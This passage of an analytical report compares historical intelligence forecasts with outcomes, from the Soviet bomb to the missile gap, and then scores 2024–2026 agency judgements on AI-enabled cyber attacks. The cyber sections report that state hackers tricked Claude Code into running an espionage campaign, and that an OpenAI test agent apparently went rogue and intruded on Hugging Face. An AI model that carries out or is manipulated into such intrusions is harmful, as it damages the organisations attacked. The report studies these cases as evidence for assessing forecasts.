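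Steury argues that American experience was a poor guide because it left out what the Soviets gained from spies, German scientists and knowing that a bomb would work. Those advantages were real, but over these 32 months they seem to have roughly offset the Soviets' handicaps, and the Soviet programme kept almost exactly to the American timetable. The lower limit was only four months late. The most probable date was much less accurate because the analysts expected Soviet engineers to be far slower than American ones.

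British analysts reasoned the same way. According to Aldrich and Coleman's *The Cold War, the JIC and British Signals Intelligence, 1948* (1989), the Joint Intelligence Committee reached January 1951 by assuming that the Soviet effort would go as fast as the American and British ones, then added about three years because it would probably go slower. Steury gives only the 1951 date, which makes the British forecast look about three years more accurate than it was.

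The low opinion of Soviet engineering rested partly on prejudice. *British intelligence and the Anglo-American 'Special Relationship' during the Cold War* (Aldrich, 1998) quotes 1945 reports by British officers that the Russians "are peasants and should be regarded as such". The British were surprised again in 1950, when the Soviet MiG-15 fighter appeared in Korea and the head of the Royal Air Force told colleagues that the Russians were four years ahead in interceptors.

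By July 1949 the American agencies had better evidence, but it pointed towards a later date for a Soviet bomb. A cover note from the US State Department reported "definite proof" of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water. A reactor that makes plutonium needs either heavy water or very pure graphite, and the Soviet stock of heavy water would not have allowed a bomb before mid-1951. There were not even rumours of suitable graphite, although the note's author did not rule it out. The Soviets used graphite, as the Americans had. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the head of the Soviet programme had told Stalin in 1946 that graphite was the quicker choice.

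Espionage explains only part of the error. According to Burr (2009), Soviet agents inside the American project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, saved Moscow a year or two. As late as July 1950, months after Fuchs's arrest, the CIA's analysts still thought the Soviets had gained nothing from spying. Taking one or two years off their forecast would have given mid-1952 or mid-1951, still at least 22 months too late.

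Historians disagree about how far organisation was to blame. Steury counts about 80 estimates from the CIA's analytical office between 1946 and 1949, none devoted to the Soviet bomb. Two contributors to the Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable Nuclear Spies* argue that central control would not have helped. They blame wrong assumptions, which survived because the government had shut out most outside scientists after the war. The Bitterfeld episode supports their view, since the office already had the information it needed but did not believe it.

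The United States discovered its mistake almost by luck. On 3 September 1949, a US Air Force plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic test on its filters. The detection network had been running routinely only since that spring, and its 111 previous alerts had all had natural causes. On 20 September, three weeks after the test, the CIA's analytical office still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviet government had not announced the test, so without those filters the forecast could have gone uncorrected for years.

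The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, then told Congress that the estimate had been wrong by only "a few months". He was counting from the earliest possible date in the estimate, but the committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, read out the most probable date.

### Huawei's 7-nanometre phone, 2023

Huawei began selling its Mate 60 Pro phone on 29 August 2023, while the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China. The research firm TechInsights took one apart for Bloomberg and found a processor that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made with a 7-nanometre process. Smaller numbers indicate more advanced generations of chip technology, and the American export controls of October 2022 had aimed to stop Chinese factories from making processors of this kind at 16 nanometres or below. Many commentators therefore concluded that the US government had misjudged China.

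It is harder to establish what officials had thought possible. The US intelligence agencies wrote in their public threat assessment of February 2023 that most of China's planned chip factories would make older types of chip, and that export controls were pushing the country towards simpler, commodity products. One advanced phone does not contradict this, because the agencies were describing where most of the effort was going. They did not say when China might produce a 7-nanometre phone processor.

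They had good reason to think a Chinese 7-nanometre phone chip was feasible. TechInsights had reported in July 2022 that SMIC was already producing a 7-nanometre chip for bitcoin mining. Engineers knew that a factory could make such chips without the extreme ultraviolet machines that China could not buy, because TSMC had done so in 2018. A phone processor is more complicated than a mining chip and must be made in much larger numbers, so the earlier chip did not show when SMIC could make one for a phone. In September 2023 Raimondo told a House committee that the government had no evidence that China could make 7-nanometre chips at scale. Two years later, the agencies were still expressing doubts about quality and volume.

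No public document appears to show that an American agency had forecast a later date, so the public evidence does not support calling the phone a missed estimate. A classified forecast may exist and may have been wrong. The public record does show that many people had treated the aim of the export controls as a prediction of what China would be unable to do. Huawei had sold phones with 7-nanometre processors made by TSMC since the autumn of 2018, so the Chinese-made version came about five years later.

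### The missile gap, 1957–1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully flown an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, American agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have its first ICBMs ready for use between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and could have 500 of them between mid-1960 and mid-1961.

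They had reduced these numbers by February 1960, but the numbers were still far too high. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975) compares that month's projections with the true figures. The last column comes from the US State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), which contains the revised estimate.

| Date | Agencies' projection, February 1960 | Air Force projection | Actual launchers | Revised estimate, September 1961 |
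|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 | |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 | 10–25 (in September) |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 | |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 | 75–125 |

The projection for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high, and the one for mid-1963 was four to five times too high. The Soviet force reached the size forecast for mid-1961 more than two years late.

The analysts had monitored the missile's test flights and photographed the test range, and could estimate the missile's range and warhead. But they had almost no evidence about how many the Soviet Union was building. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal" in a briefing note of February 1961, now in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). He wrote that his office would have preferred to give no numbers, but that the threat was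 too serious to leave them out.

Analysts assumed that one factory was producing missiles for the low end of the February 1960 range, and two for the high end. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted of mass production in February 1959, and the CIA accepted his claim as fact in a paper that June.

Test flights helped the agencies recognise that the Soviet missile programme was moving more slowly than expected. In November 1958 a panel of American missile experts expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests by the following July, but there had been only 15 by August. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace, and the agencies stopped calling it a crash effort. But they still expected the Soviets to deploy the missile they were testing. They did not know that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of these huge, awkward rockets and wait for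 a smaller model.

In 1960, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would have 150 launchers by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy estimated 50 and the Air Force 200, according to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). A large Soviet force would have strengthened the Air Force's case for funding its bombers and ICBMs, and the Army and Navy were competing with it for the same budget. These incentives do not prove that anyone deliberately skewed an estimate, but they mean that the average of the three would have been a poor summary of the evidence. Even the lowest estimate was more than 12 times the true figure.

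Satellites did most to settle how many ICBM launchers the Soviet Union had, though communications intelligence and secret sources also contributed. The American CORONA satellite made its first successful flight in August 1960, according to the history *CORONA*. In the summer of 1961 analysts identified three ICBM sites under construction, each probably for eight launchers. In September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, but the Air Force still estimated about 50.

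The pictures mattered as much for what they did not show. In 1959 analysts had reasoned that a lack of firm evidence of missile sites did not mean there were no sites, which was fair at the time. Suppose the Soviet Union had *n* sites spread evenly over the likely areas, and American cameras had covered a share *c* of those areas. The chance of having photographed none of the sites would be

(1 − *c*)ⁿ

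A force of 140 launchers would need about 18 sites with eight launchers each. If cameras had covered 10 per cent of the likely areas, analysts would have had a 15 per cent chance of seeing none of the sites, so seeing none would have been only moderate evidence against a large force. At 50 per cent coverage, that chance falls to about one in 260,000. By September 1961 the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half the likely areas, which left almost no basis for arguing that a missile force of that size might be there unseen.

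An interagency working group had reached roughly the right answer in April 1960, when it concluded that the test range was the only place with operational ICBMs. The agencies set up a permanent group to search for other sites, but the published totals stayed high for another 17 months.

In the CIA's 1968 internal review, Howard Stoertz argued that the estimates contributed to the political crisis but did not cause it. Politicians and journalists, not American intelligence, compared the Soviet forecasts with American production plans, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the resulting gap in 1960. Stoertz was defending his own agency, but he was right that readers turn a forecast for one country into a claim about a race when they compare it with the other country's figure.

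### Soviet cybernetics in the 1960s

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organisations. Soviet ideologists denounced it under Stalin and embraced it after his death. Peters writes in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* that by 1964 it was flourishing in the Soviet Union, although Western academics had largely lost interest. Its supporters wanted, among other things, to turn all scientific knowledge into computer models, according to Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet*.

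The CIA set up a branch to follow the subject, and its work alarmed some people in the White House. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy, warned that by 1970 self-teaching computers might be running whole Soviet industries. The CIA also wrote about Soviet work on AI itself, and The Black Vault's *CIA Scientific Intelligence Reports on Artificial Intelligence Research in the USSR* contains a set of these reports from September 1964, which the agency released in 2018.

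Nothing like Schlesinger's forecast had come true by 1970. The computer scientist Viktor Glushkov had proposed a national network to manage the Soviet economy, but ministries fought over who would control it, and that year the leadership declined to pay for the full version. Around the same time, the government decided to base its main line of computers on IBM's System/360, an American design from 1964.

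The CIA's share of this mistake is uncertain. The forecast that gave a date was Schlesinger's. In a later report, which used information up to June 1966, the CIA described the Soviet programme in measured terms, as "gradual, multifaceted, and programmed". But it was mainly describing an organised effort, led by a council at the Academy of Sciences. Councils and official programmes were easy to see from abroad, while working computers were scarce, so a reader in Washington could easily mistake organisation for technical progress.

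The comparison with the United States was probably misleading too. American researchers had stopped calling much of their work cybernetics but continued it under names such as computer science, control engineering and artificial intelligence. A count of cybernetics institutes would therefore have shown the Soviet Union far ahead.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In October 1981, Japan announced a national project to build a new kind of computer for the 1990s (Warren, 1982, *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact*). The computers would work by logical inference, using many processors at once. Planners hoped the machines would eventually understand speech and translate between languages. The work began in 1982 and was to take ten years.

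Japanese companies had recently taken large shares of the world markets for cars and memory chips, so many Americans took the plan seriously. The best-known warning was Feigenbaum and McCorduck's *The fifth generation* (1983), a book about what Japan's "all-out effort" could mean for the United States. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, instead described the project in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) as one attempt by Japan to break the habit of copying and contribute some innovation of its own. On that reading, the project was weaker evidence of coming Japanese dominance than a demonstrated ability to innovate would have been.

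Not all American officials were persuaded either. In a declassified memo from the CIA's files, apparently written in early February 1983, the writer asked recipients how well they expected the Japanese to do and why. The writer saw no strong commitment in Washington to a concentrated response. The writer was requesting an assessment, so the memo can't show that the agency overestimated Japan.

Governments responded all the same. Britain started the Alvey programme in 1983, after a British delegation heard the plans in Tokyo, and set aside about £350 million for it over five years. That year DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its Strategic Computing programme, on which it planned to spend about $1 billion over a decade. DARPA used competition from Japan to help make its case to Congress, but it also had military aims, such as self-driving vehicles. American companies formed a joint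 research venture in Texas under Bobby Ray Inman, who had been director of the NSA and then deputy director of the CIA.

Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in the early 1990s as a commercial failure, though it advanced a branch of programming theory, according to Boston Global Forum's *Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* (2025). Its engineers built parallel machines that ran logic programs quickly, but ordinary workstations had become so fast and cheap that few customers wanted a specialised one. In 1992 the Japanese government offered the project's software free to anyone. Computers did not understand speech or translate at the level the planners had described until decades later, and they did so using different methods.

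Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, says that planning was the most valuable part of the project. The planners had collected the views of leading experts in Japan and abroad and built a consensus around them. This also helps explain why the plan caused alarm. Foreign readers saw the hopes of their own field set out with a budget and a deadline, and many of them judged Japan by the quality of the plan.

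This was also the easiest of the five cases to check while it was under way. Japanese researchers published their results and invited foreign visitors, so other governments could ask whether the machines worked. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) was one of a series of reports that an American scientist at a US Navy research office in Tokyo made freely available online.

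### What carries over to AI

Only the bomb and missile estimates have an official forecast, a date or number, and a known outcome, so they are the best evidence of why estimates were too slow or too fast.

The American timetable closely matched the last 32 months of the Soviet effort to build a bomb, and analysts went wrong when they lengthened it without good evidence. This suggests a narrower lesson than the usual warning against assuming that a rival will repeat one's own path. An analyst of Chinese AI could start from the time an American company needed for a step, and ask for specific evidence before adding or subtracting anything. The follower has the considerable advantage of already knowing that the step is possible. The method works less well when the follower finds a cheaper way, as DeepSeek did with the model that startled investors in January 2025.

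Even a well-measured lag can depend on what counts as the same achievement. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear bomb in August 1953, nine months after the first American one. But it did not test a two-stage bomb, the design the Americans had used, until November 1955, three years after the American test.

In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Gordin finds a similar vagueness in forecasts of the first Soviet bomb. "Five years" could mean five years until a reactor, a test or a stockpile, and people who said it in 1945 were still saying it in 1948. He also notes that those with the most access to secrets tended to give the longest estimates. Leslie Groves, who had run the American project and knew how hard it had been, estimated up to 20 years. Engineers at American AI companies today are the best people to say what a step in AI development requires, but like Groves, they may overrate the difficulties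 their own company had.

Chips now play much the same role in forecasts as uranium did in 1947. Both are physical inputs that outsiders can try to count and that Western governments have tried to withhold. Poor ore slowed the Soviets, and Gordin thinks such industrial obstacles delayed them more than the physics did. But analysts in 1947 mistakenly treated an uncertain estimate of the uranium supply as a firm limit. The calcium shipments should have persuaded them that the estimate was too low. In March 1948 CIA analysts also assumed that export controls were working and had left Soviet atomic plants short of equipment. An agency that estimates China's chip supply should therefore decide in advance what evidence would persuade it that its estimate is too low.

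Theft also matters in judging AI progress, but the greater danger now may be giving it too much weight. American analysts in the 1940s gave it none, whereas officials now talk about distillation constantly. The bomb design that Soviet spies obtained remained useful after they were caught, but a developer that distils models needs new answers each time the leading models improve. An analyst who attributes nearly all of China's progress to copying will expect a sharp slowdown once the copying stops, and could be as badly surprised as the people who expected a shortage of uranium to delay the Soviet bomb.

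Analysts can avoid treating plans as output more easily with Chinese AI than they could with Soviet cybernetics. Beijing's aim to lead the world in AI by 2030 is a plan, but anyone can download many Chinese models and test them, whereas nobody in Washington could test a Soviet missile. Analysts could still mistake plans for output when outsiders cannot test the technology, as with military systems and announced data centres.

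The tendency to fill gaps with worst cases carries over most strongly to AI, because unreleased models leave the same kind of gap that missile production did. This gap is harder to close in one way, because a state needs only one secret model, whereas a missile force needed so many sites that partial coverage was bound to find some of them. If an agency can see inside one leading laboratory in ten, and one of the ten has such a model, there is a 90 per cent chance that the agency will miss it. The absence of reports would then be weak evidence of safety, but it would not be evidence of danger. Any estimate would rest mainly on assumptions, and the missile estimates show the risk of circulating figures without the assumptions behind them.

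Some features of the old cases have no counterpart in AI. A nuclear test leaves dust that an aircraft can collect thousands of kilometres away, but no known sensor detects the end of a training run. A launcher takes a year or two to build, while a company can copy a finished model to another data centre in hours. Each running copy still needs chips, so a country could match the best model but be unable to use it widely. The Soviet Union was in a comparable position in 1961, when it had a working missile but only four launchers.

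Errors in AI forecasts should also come to light faster. Correcting the missile estimates took almost four years after Sputnik. A forecast about an open-weight model can be publicly proved wrong within months, provided someone has written down what would count as failure.

### Why famous failures give no error rate

Historians write about intelligence failures because they had consequences and make good stories. The documents are also easier to find, since nobody assembles a collection on a forecast that came true and was forgotten. According to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*, the agency released 189 newly declassified documents on the missile gap in one collection.

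The effect on a reader can be large. For example, an agency might make 1,000 forecasts and get 900 right. If historians later study 20 of the 100 wrong forecasts and nine of the 900 right ones, about 70% of the cases in the history books will be failures, although 90% of the forecasts were correct. Nobody knows how likely historians were to study each kind of forecast, so readers cannot work out the true success rate from the books.

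The agencies also made accurate estimates in the same years and on the same subjects. Sputnik shocked the American public, but *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, by Ryan and Keeley, shows that the intelligence agencies had known of the plans and thought a Soviet satellite would probably reach orbit by the end of 1957. The US government announced China's first nuclear test in 1964 a few weeks before it happened. The revised missile estimate of September 1961 predicted 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, and there were 91. A former American ambassador to Moscow writes in the CIA's *Watching the Bear* that intelligence on the Soviet Union was "right more often than not". His opinion, as a satisfied user of that intelligence writing in a CIA volume, can't replace a count of right and wrong estimates, and a list of failures can't either.

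A list of past errors cannot establish whether agencies more often underestimate or overestimate the pace of foreign technology, because the two kinds of error come to light in different ways. When a rival develops something earlier than expected, the error becomes public on a known date. If a feared capability fails to appear, people may credit deterrence or export controls, or stop asking about it, and the overestimate may surface only when the archives open. Overestimates may therefore be more common than the histories suggest, but so may underestimates, since the histories omit capabilities that rivals have kept secret.

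To calculate an unbiased error rate, researchers need a complete list of forecasts compiled before anyone looks at the outcomes. Mandel and Barnes had such a list for the Canadian division, but its forecasts were about politics. No Five Eyes government has published one for technology.

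## How the published AI assessments have fared since 2024

Readers can check some of the AI judgements that British and Canadian cyber security agencies have published since January 2024, even without a complete list of forecasts. Most are in the NCSC's assessments of January 2024 and May 2025, and one is in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2025-2026*, from October 2024. They concern how attackers would use AI, whichever country built it. Checking them therefore shows whether the agencies kept up with the technology, but much less about how well they judge Chinese developers.

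The table gives the position in December 2026. Each probability comes from the agency's own scale.

| Judgement | Implied probability | Deadline | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, January 2024: AI will "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks | 95% or more | January 2026 | Attackers used AI widely, but its share of the damage is unknown | Probably right |
| NCSC, January 2024: more advanced uses are "unlikely to be realised before 2025" | 25–35% | End of 2024 | No clear public case | Right, on public evidence |
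| NCSC, January 2024: AI gives even highly capable states "minimal uplift" in moving through a network | None given | January 2026 | AI did much of this work in a campaign of September 2025 | Too slow |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, October 2024: skilled attackers will "almost certainly" try to misuse AI in novel ways | 90–99% | October 2026 | They did | Right, but easy |
| NCSC, May 2025: fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks are "unlikely to 2027" | 25–35% | Start or end of 2027 | Google reported an automated attack in November 2026 | Undecided, leaning too slow |
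| NCSC, May 2025: AI will "highly likely" help skilled attackers find unknown flaws | 80–90% | 2027 | Attackers exploited far more such flaws in 2026 | Probably right |
| NCSC, May 2025: AI will "almost certainly" shorten the time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation | 95% or more | 2027 | Hours in some cases | Right |
| NCSC, May 2025: the threat will "highly likely" grow through familiar techniques, not novel ones | 80–90% | 2027 | Mostly familiar techniques, faster and on a larger scale | Right so far |
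| NCSC, May 2025: "Technical surprise is likely" | 55–75% | None | New models far exceeded the trend in April 2026 | Right, but vague |

### January 2024: attackers would still need experts

In January 2024 the NCSC expected AI to help attackers most with researching targets, tricking people into giving up passwords and sorting stolen data. It thought human experts would remain essential in the near term for writing attack code and for lateral movement (spreading through a network after the first break-in).

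Nothing public clearly contradicts the NCSC's forecast that more advanced uses of AI were unlikely before 2025. The nearest thing to a counterexample was Google's announcement in November 2024 that its AI agent had found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. But Google was looking for flaws to fix. The NCSC did not define "more advanced uses", and a state that had achieved one would probably have kept it secret.

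The NCSC made a clearer mistake in the same assessment. It graded how much AI would help three classes of attacker over the two years to January 2026, and expected "minimal uplift" in lateral movement even for highly capable states. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign that is hard to reconcile with those grades.

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into attacking about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. People chose the targets and built the system that directed the agent. Claude then surveyed the networks, wrote attack code, collected passwords that gave it further access, and sorted the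 stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. If that refers to human effort saved, the same staff could run five to ten times as many campaigns, which is far more than minimal uplift.

The NCSC was more accurate about who would benefit. It thought it highly likely that any gain in these skills would go to groups that were already capable, and the attackers Anthropic reported were such a group. Because they used an American model, the campaign is evidence of what Chinese hackers can do with AI, but not of how good Chinese AI was.

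The NCSC explicitly assumed in its forecast that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", and advised readers to keep that assumption under review. Its glossary defines transformative AI as a system with a transformative impact on society, such as AI that learns to surpass people at most intellectual tasks. By January 2026 no model had clearly met that definition, but ordinary improvements in models' ability to program and carry out long tasks had made part of the forecast wrong. An analyst who reviewed only the stated assumption would have missed that the forecast was going out of date.

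The NCSC's broadest judgement, that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks, is the hardest to check. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis found that ransom payments to hackers fell by about a third in 2024. That does not refute the judgement, because payments might have fallen further without AI.

### May 2025: "unlikely to 2027"

In its next assessment, the NCSC dropped its assumption that there would be no breakthrough. It judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely to be developed in the period to 2027, and that skilled people would still need to be involved. This is probably the most checkable AI forecast that any Five Eyes agency has published, but the NCSC left it out of the six key judgements at the top of the document, five of which contain the phrase "almost certainly".

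Anthropic detected the Chinese campaign four months later. People still made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign, so it did not refute the forecast, though it may at first appear to. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret it had stolen, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The campaign fits well with the NCSC's other forecast, that skilled attackers would almost certainly keep experimenting with automating parts of an attack.

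The evidence from April 2026 is stronger. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, the institute's simulated corporate network. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. It also solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

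A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed the network in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three. The two models far exceeded the trend UK AISI had estimated in February. With no token limit, they solved so many of the institute's separate hacking tasks that it could no longer calculate how long a task they could handle.

These results do not settle whether the NCSC's forecast was wrong. The testers gave the models access to the network, whereas an attacker running an end-to-end operation has to get in first. The simulated network had no active defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. In December, models also completed a test network with stronger defences, but that network was still a simulation.

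The April jump supports the NCSC's remark that technical surprise was likely. The agency deserves only limited credit, because it did not say what would count as a surprise or by when it expected one. An agency that calls an event unlikely but also says to expect surprises can claim to have been right whatever happens. A more generous reading is that the remark served as a low confidence rating, warning readers that the estimate for full automation could change quickly.

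### Has anyone carried out a fully automated attack?

By late 2026 there were several candidates for the first fully automated AI cyber attack. In July, the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion that an AI agent had driven "end-to-end". Moyo (2026), in *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack*, reports that the agent came from a security test at OpenAI, not from a hostile group. In August, TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* called a different attack the first. Google claimed another first in November. These claims suggest that the security industry has no agreed test for full automation.

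The attack Google reported is the best evidence against the NCSC forecast. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the hackers' system analyzed security updates to widely used software, inferred which flaws the updates fixed and attacked those flaws automatically. Google's analysts believe no human was in the loop at any stage of the intrusion. Data on the hackers' server suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites.

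Google's account, if right, contradicts the NCSC's statement that skilled people would need to remain in the loop. People still built the system and decided to use it, but if that counted as being in the loop, no attack could ever be fully automated and the forecast could never be wrong. The Hugging Face intrusion also counts against the forecast, because the agent got into a real company's systems and, as Otto reports, did not appear to be aiming at specific targets.

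The best defence of the forecast rests on the word "advanced". The NCSC did not define it, but elsewhere in the assessment it associated advanced operations with highly capable states. The hackers Google described exploited flaws that software makers had already fixed, and their tools left conspicuous traces. Breaking into badly maintained websites is far less advanced than spending months undetected inside a defence ministry's network. Google also sells security services, so it has some interest in announcing a turning point.

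The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026), published five days after Google's report, states that attacks are "not yet fully autonomous" because people still choose the targets, set the objectives and oversee the operation. This appears to disagree with Google, but nearly the same sentences appear in the Centre's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026), which dates from October, so they may have been carried over from the earlier text rather than written as a considered reply.

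The October bulletin was mainly about Storm-0940, a hacking group aligned with the Chinese government. The group used ARTEX, a system of AI agents, against hundreds of organisations. Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* that most of the group's attempts failed, but in several cases it went from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The Canadian description of human oversight may be accurate for Storm-0940 but wrong for the hackers Google found.

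On this evidence, the NCSC was wrong that skilled people would have to stay involved, at least in simple attacks. Its forecast about advanced attacks has not clearly failed, because nobody has publicly documented one that ran without human direction. It is also unclear whether "to 2027" means the start of that year, which is only weeks away, or the end. The later date would give attackers more than twelve months to carry out such an attack, with better models than they had in November.

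### What one miss costs

The middle of the British range for "unlikely" is 30 per cent, which would give the NCSC a Brier penalty of 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not. A strict reader and a lenient one who disagree about whether it happened would therefore give the NCSC very different scores for the same forecast.

Even the worse score would prove little, because if a well-calibrated agency makes five independent forecasts of 30 per cent, there is an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) that at least one of the events happens.

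Suppose a reader thinks the agency is equally likely to be well calibrated or too slow, and that if it is too slow, events it gives a 30 per cent chance happen 60 per cent of the time. If one such event happens, the reader should raise the probability that the agency is too slow from 50 to 67 per cent, because the event was twice as likely in that case. If all three events in three such forecasts happen, the probability should rise to 89 per cent, provided the events are independent.

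An average score can look good despite a serious error. Suppose an agency gives nine safe statements a probability of 97.5 per cent and all are true, but gives one important event 30 per cent and it happens. Its average penalty is about 0.05, which is better than the 0.074 scored by the Canadian analysts who forecast political events, even though the agency got the only difficult question wrong. Since so many of the NCSC's judgements use "almost certainly", a fair scorer would report the difficult ones separately.

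### Forecasts from Canada, Australia and New Zealand

In October 2024, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security forecast, using information available that September, that skilled attackers would almost certainly attempt to misuse AI in novel ways within two years, such as by automating parts of an attack. The campaign that Anthropic detected met this description after about eleven months. The forecast was correct but easy to fulfil, because even a failed attempt would count.

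Canadian publications are more useful for checking what the NCSC forecast. In June 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned that AI had sometimes cut the time defenders had to react to an attack from days or weeks to hours. In October the Centre noted that Storm-0940 used known techniques but linked and repeated them automatically, which was new. Both statements are consistent with the NCSC's 2025 forecast.

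The NCSC had also judged it highly likely that AI attack tools would spread to more states and criminals. ARTEX was open to anyone until its developer closed the project on 8 October 2026. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says people had copied it more than 12,000 times by then. The Centre has seen servers running ARTEX target Canadian organisations for several months.

The evidence on unknown flaws is less direct. Otto reports that Google counted 22 such flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. The August figure covers only one month, and better detection could explain part of the rise.

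The agencies have since made new forecasts. In October the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security judged that AI-enabled attacks would likely become more targeted and harder to detect. The forecast will be difficult to check because it set no deadline and, if it is right, more of these attacks will go unnoticed.

In June 2026 the British NCSC forecast that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical national infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. This may come true early, since Canadian officials were already warning in September 2026 that attackers were using AI to find and attack industrial control systems in energy, water, chemicals and food. Whether those attacks are "at scale" will be a matter of opinion unless the NCSC specifies how many sectors or sites it meant.

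Australian and New Zealand officials have published fewer predictions that can be checked. In its annual threat report of October 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate judged that AI almost certainly lets attackers work faster and on a larger scale, which is a judgement about the present rather than a forecast. In February 2025, the head of Australia's domestic security service released part of an outlook to 2030, which said AI would enable disinformation and deepfakes, though both were already common. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* warns that frontier models look set to change the threat to organisations considerably, but doesn't say by when or by how much.

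### DeepSeek R1 and the two-year lead

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 four months earlier and the full version only in December. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value in one day, and many people concluded that Washington had badly misjudged China.

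The best-known official estimate from before R1 came from Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, who told a defence forum in December 2023 that the United States was a couple of years ahead of China in AI. With a lag of that length, a Chinese equivalent of o1 would have appeared in late 2026.

But Raimondo was speaking thirteen months before R1, and her figure may have been reasonable then. On the index that SCSP took from Epoch AI, the American lead in September 2023 equalled a little under two years of progress at the more recent pace, and most of it was gone by January 2025. If the index is right, the mistake was to keep using the figure through 2024, while the lead was shrinking. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, put the American lead at two to three years. By November he was saying publicly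 that China had caught up remarkably fast.

A public warning had also come on 20 November 2024, when DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model, ten weeks after OpenAI's. An analyst who tried the preview then would have had two months to revise a two-year estimate before the markets reacted.

After the release, President Trump called DeepSeek "a wake-up call" for American industry. In June 2025 his AI adviser, David Sacks, estimated that China was three to six months behind the United States. A close race helped his case against tight limits on American chip exports. Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, said in March 2025 that the White House had been watching DeepSeek since about November 2023 and that the public reaction was exaggerated. Buchanan also had an interest, since he had worked on the export controls that R1 seemed to discredit.

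Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a supporter of those controls, judged that V3, the model R1 was built on, performed close to the level of American models seven to ten months older. If he was right, China was well under two years behind, but V3 was not a major advance.

None of these statements is an intelligence assessment. The US agencies' public threat report of February 2024 described Chinese companies as world leaders in image recognition and surveillance technology but did not estimate a lag for language models, so R1 did not prove it wrong. R1 contradicted a politician's rule of thumb and investors' beliefs about what a good model costs. A classified estimate may have been just as wrong, and Buchanan's account shows only that officials were paying attention to the company, not that they expected R1 when it came.

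### Slow errors, from very few cases

Where the published assessments have clearly been wrong, they have tended to underestimate the pace of AI development, and no published judgement from these agencies has clearly overestimated it. The NCSC underestimated how much AI would help capable states move through networks, and probably how soon attacks could run without people. UK AISI's estimated trend in hacking ability also proved too slow, although the institute had not offered it as a forecast. Raimondo's estimate of a two-year lead was out of date within about a year, and in June 2026 unnamed officials told Axios that Chinese progress had surprised them.

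These are only a handful of cases, and if slow and fast errors were equally common, three errors would all be slow one time in eight by chance. The errors are also not independent, because the main ones all stem from unusually rapid improvement in AI models' ability to write code and carry out long tasks. The warnings that might have turned out too fast, such as "months, not years" in the joint statement of June 2026, were too vague to be proved wrong.

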